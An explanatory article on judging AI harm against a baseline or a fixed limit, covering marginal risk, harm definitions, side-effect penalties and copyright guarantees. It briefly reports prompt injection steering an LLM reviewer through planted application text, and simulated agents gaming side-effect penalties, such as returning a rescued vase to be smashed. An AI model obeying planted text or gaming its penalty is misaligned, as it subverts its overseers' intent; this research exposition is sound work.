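# Judging AI harm against a reference model or an absolute limit

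## What is the difference between a relative and an absolute standard of harm?

A standard of harm is a rule for deciding when an activity or product is too dangerous to allow. An absolute standard limits the total danger, such as by setting a maximum chance of a fatal failure per hour of flight. A relative standard compares the danger with that of an alternative, so a new train passes if it is no more dangerous than the train it replaces. Regulators of railways, aircraft and chemical plants have used both for decades. The choice now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers increasingly report how much danger a model adds, which differs from the total danger.

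Risk, in the usual engineering sense, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Absolute risk* is the total probability or amount of harm. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a system adds over a stated *baseline*, the situation an evaluator compares the system with. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines for AI: human performance on the same task, the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A model used as the baseline is a *reference model*. It can be real, like a competitor's product, or hypothetical, like a copy of the same system trained without one particular book.

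### An invented example

Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is 1.0% in a world without modern AI and 1.8% with the models already available. A company then releases a new model, and the chance rises to 2.0%. Suppose also that a government has set a ceiling of 1.5%. These numbers are made up.

| Standard | Calculation | Verdict on the new release |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a world without modern AI | 2.0% against 1.0% | Adds 1.0 percentage point and doubles the risk |
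| Comparison with the models already available | 2.0% against 1.8% | Adds 0.2 points, a ninth of the existing risk |
| Fixed ceiling | 2.0% against 1.5% | Over the limit by 0.5 points, but the world was already over by 0.3 |

The company can truthfully report that its model changes little. A critic can reply, just as truthfully, that AI has doubled the danger. Nobody has made an arithmetical mistake, and better measurement would not settle the matter, since they agree on every number. (Researchers call the two comparisons pre-AI and post-AI baselines, and disagree about which one a developer should use.)

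The ceiling also has a drawback, because a limit on the total shows that something has to change but not whose model has to change. If the company cancels the release, the chance goes back to 1.8%, which is still over the limit. Comparison with the available models isolates this company's contribution, but it takes the earlier 0.8 points as given.

Each risky model that another developer releases raises the baseline of available models, which tends to make the next model look less harmful under a relative standard. If the standard is an absolute limit on total harm, the same release leaves less room for the next model, which becomes harder to accept.

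A small increase in risk can still be a large harm. If a disaster would kill 100,000 people, raising its annual probability by 0.2 percentage points adds 200 expected deaths a year.

### Differences and ratios

Marginal risk is a difference, but people often express it as a ratio ("twice as likely"), and the two can rank the same cases in opposite orders. For example, suppose one model raises a novice's chance of completing a hard laboratory task from 1% to 4%, while another raises the chance of completing an easier task from 20% to 50%. The chance rises fourfold on the hard task and two and a half times on the easier one, but among a thousand people who try each task, the hard one yields 30 extra successes and the easier one 300. A ratio is useful when the starting level is uncertain and the multiplier might hold in other settings, but estimating the number of victims requires the difference.

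Published forecasts of biological risk show the same reversal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. This rose to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a fivefold rise, or 1.2 percentage points. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models an epidemic started by a lone attacker. Its yearly probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI made many more science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. That is a nearly sevenfold rise, but only 0.85 percentage points. The two estimates concern different events under different conditions, so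 they do not contradict each other, but ranking them by ratio puts GovAI's first even though the other forecast adds more to the yearly probability of an epidemic.

Ratios also work poorly at the ends of a scale. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so it can increase fivefold only from a baseline of 20% or less. *AI and biological risk* describes a similar puzzle from Anthropic's trial of its 2025 model Claude Opus 4. The company had set its risk threshold at five times the control group's score, which was 25%, so the threshold was 125%. No model could reach that on an ordinary percentage scale, and the research group Epoch AI pointed out that the scoring scale must therefore run past 100%.

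When the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined and the difference equals the total. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each risk without language models and then the amount they add, but it makes an exception for loss of control, where the AI system itself escapes human direction. That harm cannot occur in a world without such systems, so its absolute risk equals its marginal risk over a world without AI.

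### Why evaluators turn to comparison

The main reason is that nobody knows the total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, as Williams and colleagues note, and there is little evidence for estimating their probability. Expert forecasts differ too widely to make up for this. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate for human extinction from an engineered pathogen was 0.01% among generalists with strong forecasting records and 1% among specialists in biological risk. If the ceiling were 0.1%, the generalists' estimate would be well below it and the specialists' estimate would be ten times higher than it.

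Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, build a whole method on avoiding the totals. The name stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, ground truth being the known right answers against which a tester would normally mark a system. Such answers may be unknowable (no court learns what a detained defendant would have done on bail) or may arrive years late, as when an approved supplier turns out to be a fraud. They may also cost too much to collect, or an organisation may prefer not to track how accurate its staff are. So the framework subtracts:

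$$\Delta R = R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

A positive result means replacing the old process with the new one adds risk, and a negative result means it removes some. $R$ is a vector with separate entries for safety, security, fairness, privacy, cost and several other dimensions, so some entries may rise while others fall. Chen and colleagues rank one system above another only if it is no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one, and otherwise treat the two as incomparable.

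The difference between two quantities strictly can't be calculated when neither is known, so the framework relies on stand-ins that a computer can calculate from the outputs alone, such as how much a score varies over repeated runs or how often two reviewers agree. In the worked case, an organisation has two people score each application and brings in a third when their scores are too far apart. The case examined whether a language model could replace one of the first two. Both the people and the model scored consistently on repetition. But the model agreed with a human less than two humans agreed with each other, was slightly more sensitive to rewording, and shifted scores in a way that may favour large vendors. Using the model also saved reviewing time, but it exposed the process to prompt injection, where text planted in an application steers the model.

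This is useful for a manager deciding what to monitor. It does not establish that the new process is safe, because Chen and colleagues assume that the human one carried tolerable risk. They concede that existing processes often have systematic biases that nobody has measured. If the human reviewers already favoured large vendors, a model with the same bias would show no change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a wider pattern in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, in which evaluators infer that an AI system is safe because it is "no worse than baseline", although often nobody has formally certified the baseline.

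Comparison also removes less of the original difficulty than it seems to. Suppose a trial reliably shows that a model doubles the chance of a catastrophe. Doubling the tournament generalists' estimate of 0.01% adds a hundredth of a percentage point, while doubling the specialists' 1% adds a full point. The two groups would therefore disagree about the marginal risk by the same factor of a hundred as they do about the total, and anyone who wants to know whether the increase is worth worrying about has to resolve this disagreement.

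### Both standards before AI

European transport engineers call the relative standard GAMAB, for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". *Different types of risk analysis* (2018) explains that a new system should be no more dangerous than an existing one that does a similar job. A French decree of 9 May 2003 made a similar standard, GAME ("overall at least equivalent"), binding on urban guided transport such as metros and trams. STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, quotes the decree in its guidance.

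The service's newer guide for driverless road transport, the *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), shows that regulators need more than the idea of "no worse than before" to trust a relative rule. "Overall" means that a designer may make up for a weakness in one part of the system with a gain elsewhere, but may not count the lives saved because passengers leave their cars at home. The guide states that the choice of reference system sets the level of safety to be reached, so that system must have run for at least two years with a good record, and an independent assessor must review the choice. Matching a system that has proved unsafe does not count, and where no comparable system exists, the designer can carry out a separate safety study.

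Dutch planning law uses an absolute standard. It forbids houses anywhere an unprotected person would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of being killed by an accident with dangerous substances. This chance is hard to calculate. In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues (2013) report that consultants using different software had reached significantly different results, so the authorities prescribed one method and one program. This made the calculations uniform, but not necessarily right. Moving the calculated boundary by a few metres can still decide whether a house is legal, and users may forget how uncertain the boundary is.

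Even an absolute limit can be based partly on a comparison. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses the same one-in-a-million figure as a guideline for risks so low that they are broadly acceptable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* justifies the figure partly on the grounds that it is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which is about one in a hundred per year averaged over a lifetime. The limit is still absolute because it stays fixed once it is set, so a factory cannot get a looser one by pointing to a more dangerous factory next door.

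European railway law allows both relative and absolute standards. Van Veen (2014) explains in *Is it safe enough?* that a railway can justify a change by following a code of practice, making a comparison with a similar system, or estimating the risk explicitly. For technical failures that could lead directly to catastrophe, one failure per billion operating hours is low enough that the railway need not reduce the risk further. Van Veen adds that the whole procedure assumes the existing railway is safe. Railways in western Europe have long accident records to support that assumption, but evaluators of new AI models usually have no such record.

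### Comparisons inside AI thresholds

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model is too risky and what the company will then do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the frameworks of twelve companies and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as probability times severity, so none had an equivalent of the 1.5% ceiling in the invented example. Companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, with ability as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes these thresholds as levels of ability that trigger particular protective measures.

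A threshold that names something a model either can or cannot do often contains a comparison, even though it looks absolute. For example, to apply a rule about models that can "significantly help" a novice to make a biological weapon, an evaluator must decide whether the novice already has a search engine, or last year's free chatbot. Amazon's framework of February 2025, which Williams and colleagues quote, makes the comparison more explicit. Its test is whether a model provides material "uplift" (how much better people do with the model than without it) beyond public research and existing tools. The test in Meta's framework, from the same month, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, and Meta reserves its highest category for threats that would not occur without that particular model.

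Under either wording, a model can drop below the threshold without any change in its abilities because a rival has released something similar. Williams and colleagues observe that Amazon's phrase "existing tools" might include other companies' models, but the framework leaves this open. In the invented example, the new release adds either 1.0 or 0.2 percentage points, depending on how that phrase is read.

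## If harm means being made worse off, worse off than what?

Disagreements about what counts as an "existing tool" are one version of a problem that philosophers and courts have argued over for decades. Most people would say that harming someone means making them worse off, but that doesn't settle what to compare their condition with. Kamm (2003) describes two comparisons a court can make when dealing with an injury. It can compare the injured person with how they were beforehand, or with how they would have been later if nobody had wronged them. The two comparisons usually give the same answer. They give different answers when the person was about to suffer the same injury anyway, because the wrong then leaves them worse off than before but no worse off than they would have been.

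### The counterfactual comparative account

The *counterfactual comparative account* uses the second comparison. As Hanna formulates it in *Harm* (2015), an event is overall harmful for someone if they would be better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur, meaning the situation most like the real one except that the event is missing. The account explains why stealing half of someone's lottery winnings harms them even though they stay rich, and it applies to earthquakes as well as thefts.

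The comparison is sometimes hard even to state. Joel Feinberg's *Wrongful Life and the Counterfactual Element in Harming*, first published in 1986, discusses lawsuits in which a child born with a severe condition claims damages for having been born. The alternative for the child is never having existed, and many judges complained that such questions were too abstruse for courts and should be left to philosophers and theologians.

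Most criticism of the account concerns simpler stories. In a *preemption* case, one cause gets in just ahead of another that would have had the same effect. The philosopher Ben Bradley has Batman die of a heart attack moments before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have died anyway, so on this account it did him no overall harm. *Overdetermination* is similar, except that the causes act together. Two people shoot a man at the same instant, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Take away one shot and he still dies, so neither gunman has harmed him. (Several AI developers whose models each gave an attacker enough help could offer the same excuse.)

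Bradley also objects that the account implies harm where there seems to be none. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman has harmed him, though most people would say that Batman had merely failed to do him a favour.

Hanna accepts the verdict about the golf clubs, provided that Batman would otherwise have given them to Robin. The Joker harms Robin by stopping a gift that Robin would have received. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it harms him too, if only slightly. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they tend to reserve the word "harm" for conduct they disapprove of.

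In the heart attack case, he distinguishes overall harm from *pro tanto* harm. An event is pro tanto harmful if it is bad for someone in some respect, even if it is not bad for them on balance. Life-saving surgery is pro tanto harmful because it is invasive. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of his future, although on its own it deprived him of almost nothing.

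This reply depends on the idea of *plural harm*, which Derek Parfit suggested and Neil Feit developed. The two shots together harm the man because he would have lived if neither gunman had fired. *Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* objects that the two shots together don't make him worse off either. If the gunmen had not both fired, quite possibly one would have fired alone, and the man would still be dead. Comparing what happened with a world where nobody fires gives the answer people expect, but somebody has to choose that comparison.

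A case from Alastair Norcross is harder for the account. The basketball coach Bobby Knight loses his temper and chokes a philosopher called Phil. Thanks to anger management classes, Knight stops there; otherwise he would have dismembered Phil. The account implies that the choking benefits Phil. Bradley objects that people could then make their assaults count as benefits by becoming the sort of person who would otherwise do much worse. Hanna responds by changing the comparison for free actions. The new baseline is how Phil would have fared if Knight had not freely done anything of the same type, where Knight's most basic intention, to hurt Phil, determines the type. This gives the sensible verdict that the choking harms Phil, but the baseline is no longer what would really have happened.

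In *Harm and Causation*, Northcott treats any claim about harm as a comparison with a stated alternative. If Batman keeps the golf clubs, Robin is worse off than if Batman had given them to him, but no worse off than if Batman had sold them.

Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases, not just contrived ones, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that he would not have been. If a mugger had not thrown a punch, he might have walked away, or he might have pulled a knife. If Wingårdh is right, an evaluator who does not state the alternative will often have no fact to report about whether someone was made worse off.

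### Asbestos and the "but-for" test

Courts use their own version of the account, the "but-for" test, which requires a claimant to show that the damage would not have occurred without the defendant's negligence. Fordham (2003), in *Causation in the Tort of Negligence*, considers the test adequate when there is one potential cause and one defendant, but too simple when there are several potential causes.

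Mesothelioma, a fatal cancer caused by asbestos dust, shows why. Suppose a worker inhaled the same amount of dust at each of three negligent firms. Doctors cannot tell which firm's dust caused the tumour. If each firm has about a one in three chance of being responsible, the worker cannot meet the civil courts' requirement to show that a particular firm more likely than not caused his cancer. He therefore loses against each firm, even though he would have stayed healthy if all three had been careful.

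The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made an exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). As Lord Hoffmann restated it in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), a worker whom several employers had wrongfully exposed to significant quantities of asbestos could sue any of them without proving whose dust had caused the disease, as long as that employer had materially increased the risk. *Barker* limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk, but Parliament overrode this within three months. Under the *Compensation Act 2006*, if science cannot determine with certainty which exposure made the victim ill, each responsible employer is liable for all the damage and can then claim contributions from the others.

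In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the exception to an employer that had raised a woman's exposure by only about 18% above the background level in the local air. The court rejected the employer's argument that she should have to show a doubling of the risk, the point at which its dust would be as likely as the background to have caused her illness. The exception is less generous for other diseases. The At Work Partnership, an occupational-health publisher, reports that the Court of Appeal extended it to asbestos-related lung cancer in *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016). Because the 2006 Act does not cover lung cancer, each employer owed only its own share, and the claimant could recover only part of his damages.

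In these cases the courts began asking whether an employer had added to a worker's risk of illness, instead of whether that employer had made him ill. A court can answer this question about marginal risk without knowing what would otherwise have happened to the worker.

### Two formal definitions

An algorithm that chooses medical treatments needs a definition of harm in numbers. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare an action $a$ with a *default action* $\bar{a}$, which the analyst chooses. In simplified notation, the expected harm is

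$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{0,\; U_{\bar{a}} - U_a\}\right]$$

where $U_a$ is a number for how well off a person is after the action, and $U_{\bar{a}}$ is how well off the same person would have been after the default. The "max" means that only losses count, so one patient's recovery cannot cancel another's death.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered without help. Out of 100 patients, this gives:

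| What happens to the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives, and would have survived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Survives only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Dies, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Dies only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

With no treatment as the default, the expected harm is zero for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Treatment 2 also saves ten more people, so each treatment produces a net 30 extra survivors. An algorithm that maximises average survival has no reason to prefer either one, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors consistently prefer treatment 1.

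Designers can build in that preference by subtracting the expected harm, multiplied by some weight, from the expected utility. Richens and colleagues tried this on a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. In the model, a dose below the most effective one could cut the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

Penalising risk in general does not achieve the same thing. In another of their examples, Alice has money in the stock market and her software assistant finds a trade certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises variance never makes this trade, however its designers set the penalty. Instead, it changes the size of her investment or cancels it, because its objective treats losses from the market and losses from its own decisions alike.

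The verdict depends on the default, and Richens and colleagues regard this dependence as a strength. If clinical guidelines call for treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural default is treatment 1, so the doctor's inaction has positive expected harm. A passer-by with no duty of care who also does nothing causes no harm, because doing nothing is the passer-by's default.

They deal with preemption by measuring harm along selected causal paths. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have robbed him, they hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob him, so Bob would have been better off without Alice's theft. But if Alice shoots Bob because Eve would otherwise torture him to death, they count Eve's response and conclude that Alice did not harm him overall. A robbery that prevents a worse robbery can have exactly the same causal structure, so the analyst has to decide which effects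 matter.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that this gives the analyst too much freedom. Their own definition builds in a general account of causation. Roughly, an event causes an outcome if a different event would have led to a different outcome while certain other facts stayed as they actually were. Batman's heart attack qualifies because he survives if one removes it and holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. An action then harms someone if it meets two conditions:

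- the outcome is worse than a *default utility*, meaning a level of well-being that serves as the norm in the circumstances;
- the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome as opposed to a better one.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have turned out worse. This definition needs both kinds of standard, because the first condition works like an absolute threshold and the second is a comparison. It also explains why customs matter. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in a European country where tips are unusual.

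Beckers and colleagues apply the definition to a self-driving car that is eight seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle. The car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries if it had done nothing. With only those two options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says he could have swerved safely if the car had alerted him, but the manufacturer had assumed drivers need ten seconds to react. If "alert the driver" is added to the options and Bob is right about his driving, the harm is strict, but the definition does not settle whether he is right.

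The two definitions agree on most textbook cases. The table shows some cases where they can disagree, mostly taken from Richens and colleagues' reply to Beckers and colleagues.

| Case | With a default action | With a default utility |
|---|---|---|
| A patient dies after treatment 1 but would have survived treatment 2 | No harm, compared with no treatment | Harm, because a better option existed |
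| Alice keeps her golf clubs, which would have scared off the man who then robs Bob | No harm, because keeping them is the default | Alice harms Bob, as does the robber |
| A thief takes Bob's money and a colleague replaces it | The theft harms Bob | No harm, if the norm is the sum he began with |
| A drug that guidelines recommend causes a rare, severe allergic reaction | No harm if the default is the recommended drug; harm if it is no treatment | Harm |

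Beckers and colleagues offer the last case as a counterexample. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a point of comparison and doesn't imply moral approval, so the analyst should compare the drug with no treatment. This is a fair answer, but in giving it they concede that an analysis with a badly chosen default can fail to count a death as harm.

The strongest counterexample that Beckers and colleagues raise against their own definition involves a drowning soldier. One enemy sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second sniper kills the soldier. Under the definition, the officer has harmed him, because one may hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not fire when imagining a rescue. Yet no choice open to the officer could have saved him. The definition is also hard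 to compute, since it involves searching through the alternatives and the facts to hold fixed, although Beckers and colleagues expect most practical models to be small enough for this to be feasible.

### The harm rate

A decision's *harm rate* is the share of people it leaves worse off than the baseline. Treatment 2 has a harm rate of 10%, because ten patients in a hundred die only because of it. The harm rate can be high even when the average improves. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of an intervention that helps 60% of a group and hurts the other 40% by the same amount. Maximising the average means treating everyone, which gives a harm rate of 40%.

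A trial generally cannot reveal this rate, because nobody sees how the same patient fares both with and without the treatment. A large trial of treatment 2 would find 80% survival with the drug and 50% without it. Those figures fit the table above, but they also fit a harm rate of zero, if every allergic patient would have died anyway, or 20%, if every allergic patient would have recovered untreated. Treatment 1 would produce the same survival figures, so researchers need to know something about how the treatments work to tell them apart.

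Jin and Egami handle this by assuming the worst case. Anyone harmed by a treatment must do badly with it and well without it. Bad outcomes among treated people therefore set an upper bound on the number harmed, as do good outcomes among untreated people. Their procedure uses these outcomes as stand-ins for harm to calculate a score for each new person, which is low when the evidence against harm is strong, and treats only people who score below a chosen limit. If the limit is 5% and the data come from a randomised experiment, the probability that a new person receives the treatment and is worse off for it is at most 5%, even if the statistical model behind the scores is poor. This guarantee requires outcomes that are simply good or bad, and new people from the same population as those in the experiment.

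The 5% is a share of everyone the procedure considers, including those it leaves untreated. If it treats one person in ten, half of those treated could be worse off and the guarantee would still hold.

In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) extend the idea to series of decisions. They imagine four patients who each choose between surgery and medication twice. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery is the worse option in half of the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter. Their algorithm subtracts a penalty for the estimated harm rate at each step, and they prove an upper bound on the harm rate of the policy it learns.

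That estimate depends on how closely a person's outcome under one treatment tracks their outcome under the other, which no data can show. Suppose a treatment improves outcomes by one point on average, and outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point under either option. If the two outcomes are unrelated, Li and colleagues' formula gives a harm rate of 24%. If their correlation is 0.9, the rate is about 1%. Li and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a plausible range of correlations, so their method's guarantee depends on an assumption about the correlation. Jin and Egami avoid that assumption but accept a more cautious rule.

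Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI system's behaviour alone does not reveal how much harm its internal model predicts its choices will cause, because different internal models can produce the same behaviour.

### Baselines for side effects

Designers who train an AI agent to avoid *side effects*, meaning disruption that its task does not require, also have to choose a baseline. Starting in 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind studied this choice in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. They split a side-effect penalty into a baseline state and a measure of how far the world has moved from that state, and tested combinations of the two in small simulated worlds.

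The simplest baseline is the starting state, which corresponds to Kamm's comparison with how things were beforehand. It penalises every change, including those the agent did not cause. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, that can't be undone, so the agent lowers its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, although this has nothing to do with its task.

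An inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, as the counterfactual account would suggest. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no incentive to interfere. But this baseline causes trouble in another test, where a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so after collecting its reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to be smashed.

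Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a *stepwise* inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing from the agent's current situation. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent no longer has an incentive to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues added a projection into the future so that the penalty also covers delayed damage. Combined with a measure of which states the agent could still reach, this version avoided the bad behaviour in both tests.

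It also has a weakness, because restoring the baseline is sometimes the right thing to do. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent incurs a penalty for opening the door, but at the next step the open door is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The original inaction baseline would have given it a reason to close the door. Comparing a new AI model with the models already available has the same weakness.

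Doing nothing can also be a terrible baseline. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so almost anything an agent does at the wheel looks good by comparison. Following the road would be a more sensible baseline, but then the designer has to specify what normal driving is. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) instead rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This method still needs a baseline policy to rule out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, because otherwise the agent has an incentive to stop other people from doing anything irreversible.

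## Can comparison with a model that never saw a work prevent copying?

A court cannot rerun a worker's life without exposure to asbestos, so it always has to do some guessing about what would have happened. AI developers can run this kind of test for at least one harm, copying. To find out what a model would have produced without a particular book in its training data, they can train another model without the book.

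Language models memorise some of the text they train on. In an example from *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026), a model given the opening line of J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Fellowship of the Ring* continues the novel word for word. Removing all copyrighted text from the training data would prevent this but can make a model much worse, because copyrighted writing is usually of higher quality.

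To prove infringement under US law, a copyright owner must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Chance resemblance is not infringement. The US Supreme Court has given the example of two poets who write identical poems without knowing of each other, and both poems are original. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) turns access and similarity into a mathematical condition called *near-access-freeness* (NAF), which limits how far a model's outputs may depart from those of a model that never had access to the work.

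### The definition and its bound

For each copyrighted work $C$ in the training data, the developer names a *safe* model trained without access to $C$. The most direct way to get one is to delete $C$ and everything containing it, then train again, but this requires training an extra model for each work. A model trained only on data from before $C$ existed would also work.

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the real model answers prompt $x$ with output $y$, and let $s_C(y \mid x)$ be the same probability for the safe model. The real model is $k$-NAF if, for every work $C$ and every prompt $x$,

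$$\Delta\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,s_C(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le k$$

where $\Delta$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, in bits. Vyas and colleagues use two such measures:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_y \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{s_C(y \mid x)} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{s_C(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The maximum divergence depends only on the output whose probability has risen most relative to the safe model. Each bit represents a doubling in probability, so if $k$ is 3, no output is more than eight times as likely as under the safe model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages these changes in bits over all outputs, weighted by how often the real model produces them.

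With the maximum divergence, the main result takes two lines to prove. The definition means that $p(y \mid x) \le 2^k s_C(y \mid x)$ for every output. Now let $E$ be any set of outputs, such as all the texts that a court would find substantially similar to $C$. Adding up both sides over that set gives

$$p(E \mid x) = \sum_{y \in E} p(y \mid x) \;\le\; 2^k \sum_{y \in E} s_C(y \mid x) = 2^k\, s_C(E \mid x)$$

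Nothing in the proof requires $E$ to involve copying, so the same inequality can cover other harms.

Suppose the safe model would reproduce some passage by accident with probability $2^{-100}$, or about 8 in $10^{31}$. A model with a $k$ of 10 could be at most 1,024 times as likely to reproduce it, so its probability would still be no more than $2^{-90}$. The bound is useful here because the safe model's probability is so small. If a user pastes the passage into the prompt and asks for it back, the safe model will probably copy it, so the bound allows the real model to copy it too. Vyas and colleagues think this is the right result, because nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a copyrighted text into it.

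The KL version gives weaker protection. A model could recite a memorised passage in one answer out of a thousand and otherwise behave like the safe model, which would produce the passage with probability $2^{-1000}$. The maximum divergence would be about 990 bits, but the recitations are so rare that they would add only about one bit to the average. The model would therefore satisfy the KL condition with a $k$ of 1 while still reciting the passage. To get a similar bound for KL divergence, Vyas and colleagues have to assume that the logarithm of the ratio is rarely far from its average, and they add the probability that it is far from its average to the bound.

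### Splitting the data in two

Training one safe model per work is out of the question when there are millions of works. Vyas and colleagues get by with two models. Assume first that each copyrighted work appears in only one item of the training data. The developer divides the items into two halves and trains one model on each, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Whichever half contains a given work, the model from the other half is safe for it. The developer then combines them by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

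$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \min\{q_1(y \mid x),\, q_2(y \mid x)\}$$

If only one model has memorised a passage, the other gives it a tiny probability, and the combined model normally does too.

To find $k$, note that the smaller probability is never more than $q_1$ or $q_2$. So $p$ is at most $1/Z$ times either of them, which makes $k$ equal to $\log_2(1/Z)$. The value of $Z$ depends on how much the two models overlap. The *total variation distance* $d$ is half the sum of $|q_1 - q_2|$ over all outputs. It is 0 when the models are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. For any two numbers, the difference equals their sum minus twice the smaller one. Adding this up over all outputs gives $2d = 1 + 1 - 2Z$, so $Z = 1 - d$ and

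$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1-d}$$

Vyas and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each recite a memorised work half of the time and otherwise behave identically:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller of the two | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work A, which only model 1 trained on | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Work B, which only model 2 trained on | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

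Here $d$ is 0.5, so $k$ is 1 bit. Half of each original model's answers are copies, but the combined model never copies either work. Every other answer becomes twice as likely, which is the largest increase that 1 bit allows.

If the models disagree almost completely and $d$ is 0.999, then $k$ is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and copying can be up to 1,000 times as likely as under the safe model. This hardly matters if an accidental copy had probability $2^{-100}$, because the new probability is at most about $2^{-90}$. However, the disagreement increases computing time. One way to sample from the combined model is to draft an answer with the first model and reject it with a probability that depends on the second. When $d$ is 0.999, this method would reject about 999 of every 1,000 drafts.

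The combined model also differs from each half-data model by a total variation distance of at most $d$, so when those two models agree, it cannot be much worse than either. But each of them trained on only half of the data. If a work can appear in up to $m$ items, the developer must split the data into $m + 1$ parts to be sure that at least one part lacks it. A famous speech or poem may appear on thousands of web pages, which would require thousands of parts.

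Vyas and colleagues also describe a filter called CP-$k$, which lets a developer keep a model trained on all the data. That model drafts an answer, and the filter accepts the draft only if its probability under that model is at most $2^k$ times its probability under each safe model. If the filter accepts a share $\nu$ of the drafts, the guarantee is $k + \log_2(1/\nu)$ bits.

### The experiments of 2023

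Vyas and colleagues tried the filter on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They treated two extra images as copyrighted and added copies of them until the copies made up about 2% of the training set. An image generator trained on the full set reproduced both images. They then put the copies of each image in a different half of the data and set the filter's threshold at 500 bits. None of 2,000 filtered samples matched either image, and the filter rejected only 3.5% of the drafts.

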